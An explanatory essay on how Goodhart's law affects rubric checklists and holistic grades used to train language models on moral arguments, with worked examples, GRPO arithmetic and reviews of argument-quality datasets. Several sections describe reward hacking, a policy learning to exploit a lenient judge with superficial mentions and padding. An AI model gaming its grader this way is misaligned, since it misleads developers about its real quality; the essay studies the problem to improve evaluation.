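# How Goodhart's law affects rubric checklists and overall grades of moral arguments

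## Goodhart's law, rubrics and overall grades

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working as a measure once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks in several countries had tried to control inflation by targeting a quantity that had a stable relationship to it. In most cases, the relationship broke down once the banks targeted the quantity, according to *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020). Goodhart's own version was that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," dates from 1997.

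Goodhart's law applies to language models because training one consists largely of increasing a number. For arithmetic or code, a checker can produce that number by comparing the output with the right answer or running the program. Moral arguments have no answer key, so developers who want a model to argue better about ethics have to use grades instead. Training requires a great many grades, so the grader is usually a second language model, called the judge, which can work through a checklist of criteria or give one overall grade. Either kind of grade is a proxy for the target, which is the quality of the argument (itself a contested matter). The model being trained, called the policy, learns whatever raises the proxy. The popular wording of the law instead uses "target" to mean the score that people aim at.

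Reward hacking occurs when the proxy rises while the target stagnates or falls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, roughly how often very large gaps occur. A model that learns to add caveats that change nothing in its arguments would show the weak form, or the strong form if it also dropped its reasoning to make room for them. The training score looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a second measurement that was not used in training. This often comes from a reference judge, a stronger or independent model that only checks the results. The reference judge is also a proxy, but the policy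 has had no chance to adapt to it.

### How a grade changes what a model writes

The simplest way to optimize against a judge is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n answers to the same prompt, and the system returns the one the judge scores highest. The policy does not change, so every answer is one it could have written anyway. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far this moves the output from the policy's ordinary writing, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The distance grows only with about the logarithm of n, reaching roughly 6 for a thousand answers and roughly 10 for 60,000, the most they tried.

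However, a short distance does not guarantee safety. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a flaw in the scorer can lie close to the policy's normal behavior, where even mild selection will reach it. Suppose the policy writes an answer that fools the judge once in a thousand attempts. With 16 candidates, the chance of getting at least one such answer is under 2 percent. With a thousand candidates, the chance is 63 percent, and that answer will be selected if the judge rates it above all the others.

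Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Many of the experiments with rubrics use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. One round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used 16.
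2. The judge scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The next group comes from the adjusted policy.

*OR Else* (2026) explains that a positive advantage means only that an answer scored above the group mean. Training therefore makes a poor argument more likely if the other answers to the same prompt scored worse, and a good argument less likely if the others scored better. If all the answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the round provides no training signal, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) discusses.

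Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the advantages larger when a group's scores vary little, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the method's biases. A group in which one answer scores 0.76 and three score 0.75 yields the same advantages as a group in which one scores 1 and three score 0. A judge's slight and possibly mistaken preference between nearly equal arguments can therefore change the policy as much as a large difference in quality would.

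Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects or trains for high scores. It rises with the number of candidates in best-of-n and with the number of training steps in reinforcement learning. Neither method requires the policy to represent the judge. Wahi observes that keeping the outputs that score well is enough to concentrate probability on the judge's mistakes. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, while training can turn a once rare habit into the policy's normal way of answering, on new prompts as well as old ones.

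### The four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which optimization breaks the link between a proxy and a goal. They note that the four often occur together, but each has its own cause.

A noisy score is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If the score equals quality plus random error, the highest-scoring answers will have both higher quality and more upward error than average, so their scores will overstate their quality. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but a coach who expects the general trend to hold as strongly for the chosen team will be disappointed. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. An evaluator can identify it by estimating how much of the winning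 score is error.

In extremal Goodhart, the score and the target agree on ordinary cases, but optimization pushes into cases far outside that range, where they may not. Manheim and Garrabrant mention gauges that read systematically too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand, so the usual relation between measured wind and storm damage fails on the days when it matters most. The error need not be random; such a gauge might give the same wrong reading every time. Assessing this problem requires knowing whether anyone has compared the score with the target on cases this unusual.

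In causal Goodhart, a feature tends to accompany quality but doesn't produce it, so adding the feature doesn't improve quality. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with umbrellas, which people carry when it rains, though carrying one doesn't cause rain. The most direct case is a teacher who raises the marks on a set of tests. The marks used to reflect learning, but raising them doesn't teach the students anything.

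Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with aims of its own. In the usual example, which may never have happened, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the money. Thomas and Uminsky retell a better-documented case from emergency departments in England in the 2000s. Under pressure to meet waiting-time targets, some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances and turned stretchers into "beds" by putting them in hallways. According to official figures, 90 percent of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69 percent of patients said they were. The test for this form of Goodhart's law is whether somebody with a stake in the score has adapted to the way the measure works.

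A single symptom can come from more than one of these sources. Gao and colleagues, who trained models against learned imitations of human preference, give the example of long answers. Longer answers may have been better among the examples the grader learned from, up to a length that the policy then far exceeded, which would be extremal Goodhart. Or informative answers may have happened to be long, and the policy produced the length without the information, which would be causal Goodhart. Checking the grader on very long answers would help in the extremal case but do little in the causal one. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart in 2022, because they judged the models involved too weak to carry out adversarial strategies.

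*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes this classification. It objects that the regressional kind hardly seems to be what the original law was about, that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and, more tentatively, that the adversarial kind is defined by agents while the others are defined by statistics. The last point is especially awkward for language models, because a training run can push answers toward a judge's blind spot without anything in the policy that resembles an intention to get there. Whether an adversary was at work is then partly a matter of definition. The four questions are still useful because an investigator needs different evidence to answer each one.

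Demski and Garrabrant add that the four types appear in a rough order as optimization grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and finally adversarial. If they are right, a grader that holds up under light selection may still fail under stronger selection, when the later types appear.

### From a checklist to a single mark

Consider a prompt that asks for a moral argument. A dying friend left you some money, and you promised to use it as he asked. May you break the promise in order to give the money to a hospital? A developer who wants to grade answers with a checklist might write six criteria:

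1. The answer explains the weight of the promise.
2. It explains the benefit to the patients.
3. It raises the strongest objection to its own conclusion.
4. It weighs the two claims against each other and gives a reason for the result.
5. It reaches a verdict.
6. It states what remains uncertain.

Such a list is a rubric, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. The paper orders grading formats by how finely they divide quality, from a single overall judgment, through separate scores for a few dimensions, to minimal yes-or-no items. A rubric is decomposed when the judge rules on each item separately and a formula combines the verdicts. All six items above are presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something. A rubric can also contain absence criteria,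 such as "makes no false claim about what the friend asked for" or "does not pad".

Additive scoring is the usual way to combine the verdicts. In the version of Gunjal and colleagues, who call it explicit aggregation, the judge gives each criterion a verdict c of 1 (met) or 0 (not met), each criterion has a weight w, and for a rubric of k criteria

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

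The division keeps scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. The rubrics had 7 to 20 items, weighted 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional. Items about pitfalls had a weight of 0.9 and were phrased positively ("avoids misinformation"), so an answer earned points for avoiding the fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a variant that gives faults negative weights, divides by the positive weights only and limits the result to between 0 and 1. In both versions, an answer that misses the most important item can earn the points back on other items.

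*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* limits this by sorting each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. The formula multiplies the verdicts within a group, so the group earns the combined weight of its criteria if all of them hold and nothing if any verdict is 0. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. Points from one group can still make up for the loss of another.

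In whole-list scoring (implicit aggregation, in the papers), the judge reads all the criteria together with the answer and returns one score. Gunjal and colleagues used a rating from 1 to 10. The judge weighs the criteria against each other without an explicit formula, so nobody can inspect how it made the trade-offs. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, offers a possible reason why training turns out differently when item scores are summed instead. A single score may stop rising once meeting further criteria no longer changes the judge's overall verdict, whereas a sum rises with each criterion met.

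A holistic grader sees only the prompt and the answer, with no list of criteria, and gives one overall judgment by its own standard. It is easy to confuse with whole-list scoring because both return a single number, and Gunjal and colleagues describe the whole-list number as holistic. They trained one policy on ratings from a judge that had the rubric and another on ratings from a judge that had only the prompt and the answer, and the first did better. If whole-list scoring beats additive scoring with the same criteria, that is evidence against adding up scores for individual criteria, but it doesn't support dropping the criteria.

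### Two answers about the promise

Answer A is a short argument for keeping the promise. It argues that the promise is more binding because the friend can no longer check on it or release anyone from it. It grants that the patients would gain, but argues that money can nearly always do more good elsewhere, and that promises about money would mean nothing if this were enough to cancel them. It adds that the hospital's claim would outweigh the promise if patients would die without this particular sum, but that nothing in the case suggests this. Answer A mentions no objection to this reasoning and expresses no doubt about it. It meets criteria 1, 2, 4 and 5.

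Answer B is longer and more polished, with a heading for each topic. It states that promises matter, especially to the dying, that hospitals save lives, and that some would object that the dead cannot be harmed. Its conclusion is that, having carefully weighed both sides, one should on balance keep the promise, though thoughtful people will disagree. The answer covers every topic on the list but gives no reason why the promise should outweigh the patients' interests, so its verdict could be reversed without changing anything else.

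A lenient judge accepts the mention of a thing as the thing itself, so it ticks criterion 4 for B because B contains the word "weighed". With equal weights, additive scoring then gives B 6/6 and A 4/6. The table shows the scores when the judge is strict about criterion 4, when that criterion counts triple, and when criteria 1, 2, 4 and 5 form one group and criteria 3 and 6 another.

| Scoring | Judge on criterion 4 | Answer A | Answer B |
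|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, equal weights | lenient | 4/6 | 6/6 |
| Additive, equal weights | strict | 4/6 | 5/6 |
| Additive, criterion 4 counts triple | lenient | 6/8 | 8/8 |
| Additive, criterion 4 counts triple | strict | 6/8 | 5/8 |
| Two groups | lenient | 4/6 | 6/6 |
| Two groups | strict | 4/6 | 2/6 |

A lenient judge gives B full marks under every scheme, because B passes every item and changing the weights or groups can't lower its score. A strict judge rejects B's claim to have weighed the two sides but still puts B ahead under equal weights, because B earns two points for a perfunctory objection and a stock admission of doubt and loses only one for the missing reasoning. Answer A scores higher only when the judge is strict and the weighing counts for more than one point.

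The scores also depend on how the criteria are grouped. If the developer had paired them in list order (1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6), the strict judge would have given A 2/6 and B 4/6, because A would have lost the point for its weighing by omitting the objection and the point for its verdict by omitting the doubt.

Some developers try to reduce this leniency. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs the judge to distinguish superficial mention from partial, adequate, strong and near-ideal treatment, and to give no credit for length, headings or confident wording as such. On such a scale, B would lose points on nearly every item. How well this works depends on how well the judge can recognize superficial treatment, which in a moral argument requires the judge to do some moral reasoning too.

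With whole-list scoring, the judge could notice that B's six parts do not connect and mark it down, but the list could also lead it to do a quick count of topics. A holistic grader has no list of topics to count. It may prefer A, because only A argues for its conclusion, or it may equally prefer B for its headings and even-handed tone. Since it returns only an overall judgment, the developer would have no item-by-item record to check to find out why.

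Training reinforces whichever answers the grader scores higher. Suppose GRPO draws four answers to the prompt, three like A and one like B, and the lenient judge scores them with equal weights. The mean is 0.75, B's advantage is about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58, so the update makes answers like B more likely. With the strict judge, B's lead shrinks from two points to one, but the advantages stay the same because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion. Best-of-4 would return B in both cases. If the updates under the lenient judge continue until all four answers in a group resemble B, every score is 6/6 and every advantage is zero, so an answer that does weigh the two claims would earn no extra reward for doing so.

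## What a grade of a moral argument is meant to measure

Anyone who claims that a checklist made a model's moral arguments worse needs some idea of what a better argument is. Grading the verdict isn't enough, because careful people reach opposite conclusions about the promise to the dying friend, and both sides can argue well.

Suppose one person argues that giving the money to the hospital would be wrong because it would break a promise to a dying person, and such promises are absolutely binding. Another argues that giving it would be right because it would help others most, and people should always do whatever helps others most. Both arguments are valid, meaning that each conclusion must be true if its premises are. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, and these two can't both be sound because their conclusions contradict each other. But neither person can prove their premises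 to the other. A grader who can't establish which premises are true can only ask which are acceptable, and the answer may depend on what the grader already believes.

### Fifteen dimensions of argument quality

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) lists fifteen dimensions of argument quality, drawn from theories of logic, rhetoric and debate. Three annotators scored 304 short texts from debate websites on each dimension, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Each figure is for the two annotators who agreed most, so it overstates the agreement among all three.

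| Main dimension | What it requires | Narrower dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (0.44) | The premises are acceptable and relevant, and together they support the conclusion | Acceptable premises (0.46), relevant premises (0.47), sufficient premises (0.44) |
| Effectiveness (0.45) | The text persuades its audience | Credibility (0.37), emotional appeal (0.26), clarity (0.35), appropriate style (0.36), arrangement (0.39) |
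| Reasonableness (0.50) | The text helps to resolve the issue in a way its audience can accept | Acceptability to the audience (0.44), relevance to the issue (0.42), rebuttal of foreseeable objections (0.27) |
| Overall quality (0.51) | | |

The list includes sufficiency in place of formal validity, because in most everyday arguments people give reasons for a conclusion without claiming to prove it.

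An argument can have some of these properties and lack others. The premise that the friend was generous is easy to accept but irrelevant to whether the promise binds. A moving description of his last hours might persuade many readers without giving them a reason to think it does. Answer A, the short argument for keeping the promise, had relevant premises and gave them some force, but it mentioned no objection. Wachsmuth and colleagues give the example of an argument that executing murderers violates everyone's inalienable right to life. The argument is clear and its conclusion seems to follow, but some readers will reject the premise.

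Answers to objections were rare in these texts. On rebuttal, 231 of the 304 texts got the lowest score and only one got the highest. This also explains the low alpha. The annotators agreed unanimously more often on rebuttal than on anything else, but agreement raises alpha only slightly when most texts get the same score.

The annotators' scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81, so they seldom judged a text to be persuasive but badly reasoned. Perhaps good reasoning persuades people, or perhaps the annotators had trouble telling the two apart. Either way, the correlation comes from texts that people wrote for a debate website, and it might not hold for texts written by a model being trained to persuade a judge.

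*Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024) reviews 83 later papers and still identifies differing definitions and subjective ratings as the main obstacles to assessing argument quality. Two of the studies it discusses suggest that an audience's personality and existing beliefs often matter more for persuasion than the language does. In training, the judge is the audience, so a grade for persuasiveness partly measures how well an answer suits that judge.

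### Rating the argument instead of its conclusion

People who disagree about a moral theory can still agree that an objection to it is a serious one. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, built their dataset on this idea. It contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, on topics that include ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. The raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

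- **Centrality:** how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique says is true.
- **Clarity:** how precisely a careful reader can work out what the critique means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of the text neither argues nor clarifies anything.
- **Single issue:** whether the critique keeps to one objection.
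- **Overall:** how good the critique is, all things considered.

Centrality multiplied by strength estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. A product of 0.25 means that a reader convinced of the position should lose a quarter of that confidence. To get the overall score, the rater adjusts this product for insight, clarity, errors and padding. A perfect refutation in a rambling text full of mistakes might get only 0.5.

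An overall grade can be far from an average of the parts, as one example in the dataset shows. The position is a supposed proof that facts alone can establish a moral duty: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, since that premise is only about what somebody believes. (A better critique is that the hidden "ought" is in the second premise.) The three raters gave the mistaken critique full marks for centrality, clarity and keeping to a single issue, and found no dead weight in it, but they scored both its strength and its overall quality at or near 0. An equally weighted average of the six separate scales, counting the absence of dead weight as a merit, would be about 0.67. The language model Claude Opus 4 accepted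 the objection and rated the same critique 0.9 overall.

To test agreement, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them, all without seeing each other's scores. On a measure that averages the differences across the scales, their initial ratings differed from the group's eventual average by 0.08 to 0.13. After seven or eight hours of meetings, the difference was 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5, the best of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested in 2025, differed by 0.17. The raters' final agreement reflects long discussion among a few colleagues, and Cooper alone rated nearly all of the full dataset. However, the raters had instructions to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, and they came to agree closely on the strength of one critique though they disagreed about its conclusion.

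Most large disagreements were about how to interpret a text, but moral intuitions also contributed. One critique compared a person born without legs to a person whose legs the government removed at birth, to argue that poverty can restrict freedom. Its overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, and discussion did not resolve the disagreement. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their own intuitions influenced such ratings, and that people's intuitions are often closely related to their conclusions.

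Background knowledge also complicated the grading. One position is that choosing a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of this position relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find that view plausible at first, but philosophers know of serious objections to it. The raters did not always agree on how much those objections should count against the critique.

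### A rubric for every dilemma

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, produced an instrument much closer to the checklists that developers use in training. They recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy to write a separate rubric for each of 1,000 dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, for instance on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. In others an AI system has to decide what to do itself. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, about 23 per dilemma, along five dimensions:

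| Dimension | What the criteria concern | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Finding the relevant moral considerations and assumptions | 39% |
| Logical process | Explaining how the considerations bear on each other | 24% |
| Helpful outcome | Making the available actions and their implications clear | 16% |
| Clear process | Setting out well-supported reasoning step by step | 13% |
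| Harmless outcome | Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 8% |

Each criterion has a weight from +1 (slightly important) to +3 (critically important), or from −1 to −3 if it describes a fault. An answer that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones should score 100, and the reverse should score 0. If credit is proportional to weight, the published distribution of weights implies that an empty answer would score about 10, because it has none of the faults. The other 90 points are for meeting the experts' positive criteria. Longer answers have more chances to meet them, so *MoReBench* also has a version of the score that penalizes length.

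Two experts independently judged whether answers from three models met the criteria for 100 dilemmas. Their agreement was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance. This looks much better than the agreement on the fifteen general dimensions, but the task was easier because each question was specific to the dilemma and had a yes-or-no answer. Two people can also agree that an answer mentions the cook's feelings and still disagree about whether a good answer must mention them.

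Chiu and colleagues also tested whether their rubrics favor one verdict over the other. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group argued for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems. Since chance decided which conclusion the first group defended, a rubric that favored one side of each dilemma would have helped both groups about equally often, and the averages would still have been close. A better test would measure the gap between the two arguments within each dilemma. The result does show that experts trying to write a good argument of around 500 words fell well short of what other experts had listed.

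A companion set of 150 dilemmas avoids some of the dispute over premises by specifying a moral theory. The experts wrote each rubric strictly within one of five theories, such as Kant's ethics or Bentham's utilitarianism, which says the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. A grade then measures how well an answer reasons from the theory, not whether anyone should accept it.

### How complete can a rubric be?

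If the list of criteria were complete, another competent author would have little to add. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had 13 language models follow *MoReBench*'s original instructions to write rubrics for its 500 public dilemmas. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, rubrics from seven models (three of the most capable and four small ones) covered 81 to 89 percent of the content of the human rubrics.

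Zhu and Lazar then looked for points that appeared on only one side. They used rubrics from 11 of the 13 models and chose the 100 dilemmas in which the human rubrics seemed to have the most unique content. A point counted as unique only if neither a text-similarity measure nor a language model found it on the other side. They found 5,748 points listed only by the models and 2,542 listed only by the philosophers, a ratio of 2.26. For each model and dilemma, an average of about five points were missing from the human rubric and between two and three from the model's.

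Some of the points found only in the models' rubrics are not moral considerations in the usual sense. Of these points, 2,559 concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, and 829 concerned uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective. Without these two categories, the ratio falls to about 1.4. The philosophers listed slightly more points about consequences than the models did. Zhu and Lazar note that people could dispute whether some of the models' additions are substantive moral considerations. Still, each side listed points the other missed, so a good answer could make several relevant points and earn no credit for them.

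The wording of the criteria also affected the scores. The original instructions called for criteria that most good answers would satisfy, whatever line of argument they took. Two language models checked the human-written criteria for this and rewrote 44 percent of them. The average score of the 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, although their answers had not changed. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that the earlier scores understated the quality of the models' moral reasoning.

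However, a more general criterion can also be easier to satisfy without reasoning. Many of the human criteria required an answer to identify a consideration and explain how it affected the overall reasoning, which Zhu and Lazar regard as bundling two things together. Criterion 4 in the promise rubric, for example, required an answer to weigh the two claims and give a reason for the result. Removing the requirement for a reason would have given Answer B, the polished survey of topics, a point it had not earned. The small model Gemma 3 4B also scored almost the same as GPT-5.4 both before the rewriting (69.7 and 70.2) and after it (89.0 and 89.9). Small models may really be that good at moral analysis, but a list of points may also miss what makes one analysis better than another. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that this kind of rubric does not test whether a recommendation coheres with the argument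 for it.

### Sadler's case against preset criteria

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that no preset list of criteria for university coursework can capture everything a competent assessor responds to. Published lists for essays commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but one collection assembled from such lists had more than 50 and was still not exhaustive. Any list short enough to use therefore leaves out qualities that are important in some essays. A marker who discovers while reading that a missing criterion is crucial must either use it, which breaks the implicit agreement with students about how their work will be graded, or ignore it and give a grade the marker thinks is wrong.

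A longer list would not remove the difficulty, because some essays do well on every criterion but are mediocre as a whole. Sadler proposes a strict test, under which a list is sufficient only if nobody can find or write an outstanding work that fails to excel on some of the criteria, or a work that is strong on all of them but not of high quality. If Answer A is the better argument about the promise, the six-item rubric fails both parts of this test when the judge is lenient, because Answer A misses two items and Answer B passes all six.

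The article's evidence comes from conversations with academics, and it does not establish how often these conflicts occur. Some of it is also evidence against treating a completed checklist as an explanation of the grade. Sadler reports that markers often form an overall impression first and then adjust the scores for individual criteria until the total matches. He observes that markers frequently agree on the grade but differ on the criteria, which is consistent with the finding that the annotators who rated fifteen dimensions agreed most on overall quality.

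The obvious reply is that nobody can check or contest an unstated criterion. A philosopher who reads the promise rubric can object that criterion 5 is unfair to people who have good reasons for withholding a verdict. A holistic grader provides no stated criterion to object to. Sadler concedes that assessors can keep the basis of a holistic judgment more or less private. They can explain their grade afterwards, but the explanation may not accurately describe how they reached it.

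This reply shows that a list is easier to correct, but not that its scores are more accurate. Omissions from the list also do more harm in training than in ordinary marking. A student may give a good reason even if the rubric has no points for it, but a policy under strong optimization pressure can lose any quality that takes up space and earns no points.

### Stand-ins for the truth

Researchers can get the second measurement, which shows whether training improved the arguments, in several ways. The measurement they choose determines whether they would notice if training on the promise rubric with a lenient judge had produced a model that always writes like Answer B.

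Expert ratings have the best claim to authority, since experts can read the argument and look for the missing reason. But they are slow. Short critiques in the dataset of Cooper and colleagues took 5 to 15 minutes each, and *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* reports that some ratings took more than half an hour. At ten minutes per answer, rating 16 answers to a single prompt would take nearly three hours. Experts can therefore check a sample at the end of training but can hardly supply the grades during it. Their ratings also reflect disagreements over interpretation and intuition, which the dataset's raters could not fully resolve.

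A method that takes less work is to train on some of the rubric's criteria and use the rest only for checking. If the training criteria improve while the held-out criteria stagnate, the policy has learned something specific to the training criteria. But if the held-out criteria also reward mentions, a policy that briefly mentions everything will satisfy them too. The same person usually wrote both sets of criteria, so both will omit anything that person overlooked.

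Giving the whole rubric to a stronger judge tests the verdicts on its items, not the choice of items. A stronger judge would probably notice that B never weighs the two claims, and a large gap between the two judges' scores would show that the policy had been exploiting the weaker judge's leniency. However, better judging cannot correct a rubric's weights, and even the strict judge put B ahead of A when every item counted equally.

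A holistic grader can respond to qualities that the rubric omits, so it might catch this. But using its grades as the measure of real quality makes a comparison of rubrics and holistic grades circular. Suppose that training on a rubric and training on holistic grades each improve the real quality of a model's arguments by 0.2. Holistic training also teaches the model an even-handed tone that adds nothing to the arguments, and the reference grader adds 0.1 for this tone. The measured improvement will then be 0.3 from holistic training and 0.2 from rubric training, and the whole difference will come from a bias that the reference grader shares with the grader used in training. Using a different model as the reference grader helps only to the extent that its biases differ.

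Sadler's argument has the same weakness. To apply his test, someone has to judge holistically, without consulting the criteria, that an essay is outstanding. When such an essay scores poorly on the criteria, Sadler takes this as a sign that the criteria leave something out, but a defender of the criteria could answer that the marker was too impressed by the essay. Sadler assumes for the sake of argument that each work has a "true" appraisal, and admits that this leaves open what such an appraisal could be.

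The choice of reference grader can also favor rubric training. A stronger judge that uses the training rubric has this bias, because it gives points for the items that the policy learned to include. Expert ratings do not fully avoid this kind of bias, since an expert who gives one overall mark is grading holistically and an expert who ticks criteria is applying a rubric. So when holistic graders reject answers from rubric training, as they do in some experiments, the answers may be bad or the graders may simply have different standards. But if a model trained on holistic grades also did better on the rubric, or if holistic graders preferred a model trained on the rubric, standards shared by the training grader and the reference grader could not explain the result.

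## Regressional effects: selecting for error in the grade

A judge with no bias toward length, headings or an even-handed tone would still make random mistakes, so the answer it scores highest tends to be one it graded too generously. A short calculation shows how much quality we lose to this regressional effect. It also provides the best argument for checklists, which is that random mistakes on separate criteria partly cancel.

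### How much of a winning score is error

Suppose the quality of a policy's answers to one prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge's score is the quality plus an independent error, also normal, with mean 0 and variance v. The scores then have variance 1 + v, of which quality contributes 1. For an answer with score s,

expected quality = s / (1 + v).

With v = 1, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, and the rest of its score is error.

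The same factor gives the result of best-of-n sampling. Let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + v), so the winner's expected score is m√(1 + v). Dividing by 1 + v gives

expected quality of the best of n = m / √(1 + v).

With 16 candidates and v = 1, the winner has an expected score of 2.50 and an expected quality of 1.25. A judge that made no errors would pick an answer with an expected quality of 1.77. With a thousand candidates, the winner's expected quality rises to 2.29 and its expected score to 4.58. In this model, stronger selection never lowers the expected quality, but the score overstates the improvement by a growing amount.

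El-Mhamdi and Hoang express the same relationship as the correlation between score and quality, which is 1/√(1 + v), or 0.71 when v = 1. Selection achieves the same share of the possible improvement.

Roughly the same share applies to one round of GRPO, because error increases the standard deviation that the algorithm divides by. Over thousands of rounds, however, errors unrelated to the answers' content mostly cancel, because they favor different kinds of answers in different rounds. Such errors therefore slow training more than they misdirect it, but errors that favor the same kind of answer every time accumulate.

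### What averaging over criteria gains

Now suppose the judge rules on k criteria instead of giving one grade. Each verdict measures the same quality with an error of variance v, and any two of these errors have correlation r. The variance of the average error combines k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k², which simplifies to

variance of the average error = v(r + (1 − r)/k).

The table shows the expected quality of the best of 16 answers when v = 1. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real judge.

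| Number of criteria | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same as one holistic grade) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| No limit | 1.77 | 1.55 | 1.40 |

If the errors on each criterion are independent, a checklist of 20 criteria selects answers nearly as good as those an error-free judge would select. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the gain over a holistic judge is smaller but still substantial. The holistic judge would need about 40 candidates to find an answer as good as the one the checklist finds among 16. Most of the gain comes from the first five criteria. After that, most of the remaining error is shared across criteria, so adding more does little to reduce it.

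The comparison assumes that a verdict on one criterion measures quality as accurately as an overall grade. This favors the checklist, because a yes-or-no verdict on one aspect of an argument is a crude measure of the whole. If each verdict had three times the error variance of the overall grade, 20 criteria with r = 0.3 would be no more accurate than that grade.

### Errors that the criteria share

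The errors are unlikely to be independent if the same judge scores every criterion. One reason is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the score on each criterion. A judge impressed by the polish of Answer B, which surveyed topics but gave no reason for its verdict, might be more willing to accept that it weighed the two claims.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) try to limit this in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, by asking the judge about each criterion in a separate call. They cite earlier research for the benefit but do not measure it. Separate calls can keep one verdict from influencing the next, but the same model still reads the same text each time. If it mistakes a mention of weighing for actual weighing, it will probably also mistake a mention of an objection for a serious objection.

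Leniency is harmless if it adds the same amount to every score, because the ranking stays the same and GRPO subtracts the group mean. It does harm when it raises the scores of weaker answers more. In the promise example, the lenient judge gave Answer B an unearned point for criterion 4. It could not do the same for Answer A, the short argument with real reasoning, because A had already earned that point.

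*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a formula for the case where error and quality are correlated. If v is the variance of the error and d is its covariance with quality, the expected quality given score s is s(1 + d)/(1 + v + 2d). With v = 1 and d = −0.5, so that errors tend to raise the scores of weaker answers, the expected quality of the best of 16 is 0.88, down from 1.25 when error and quality are uncorrelated. Averaging over more criteria would not help if the judge made the same error on each.

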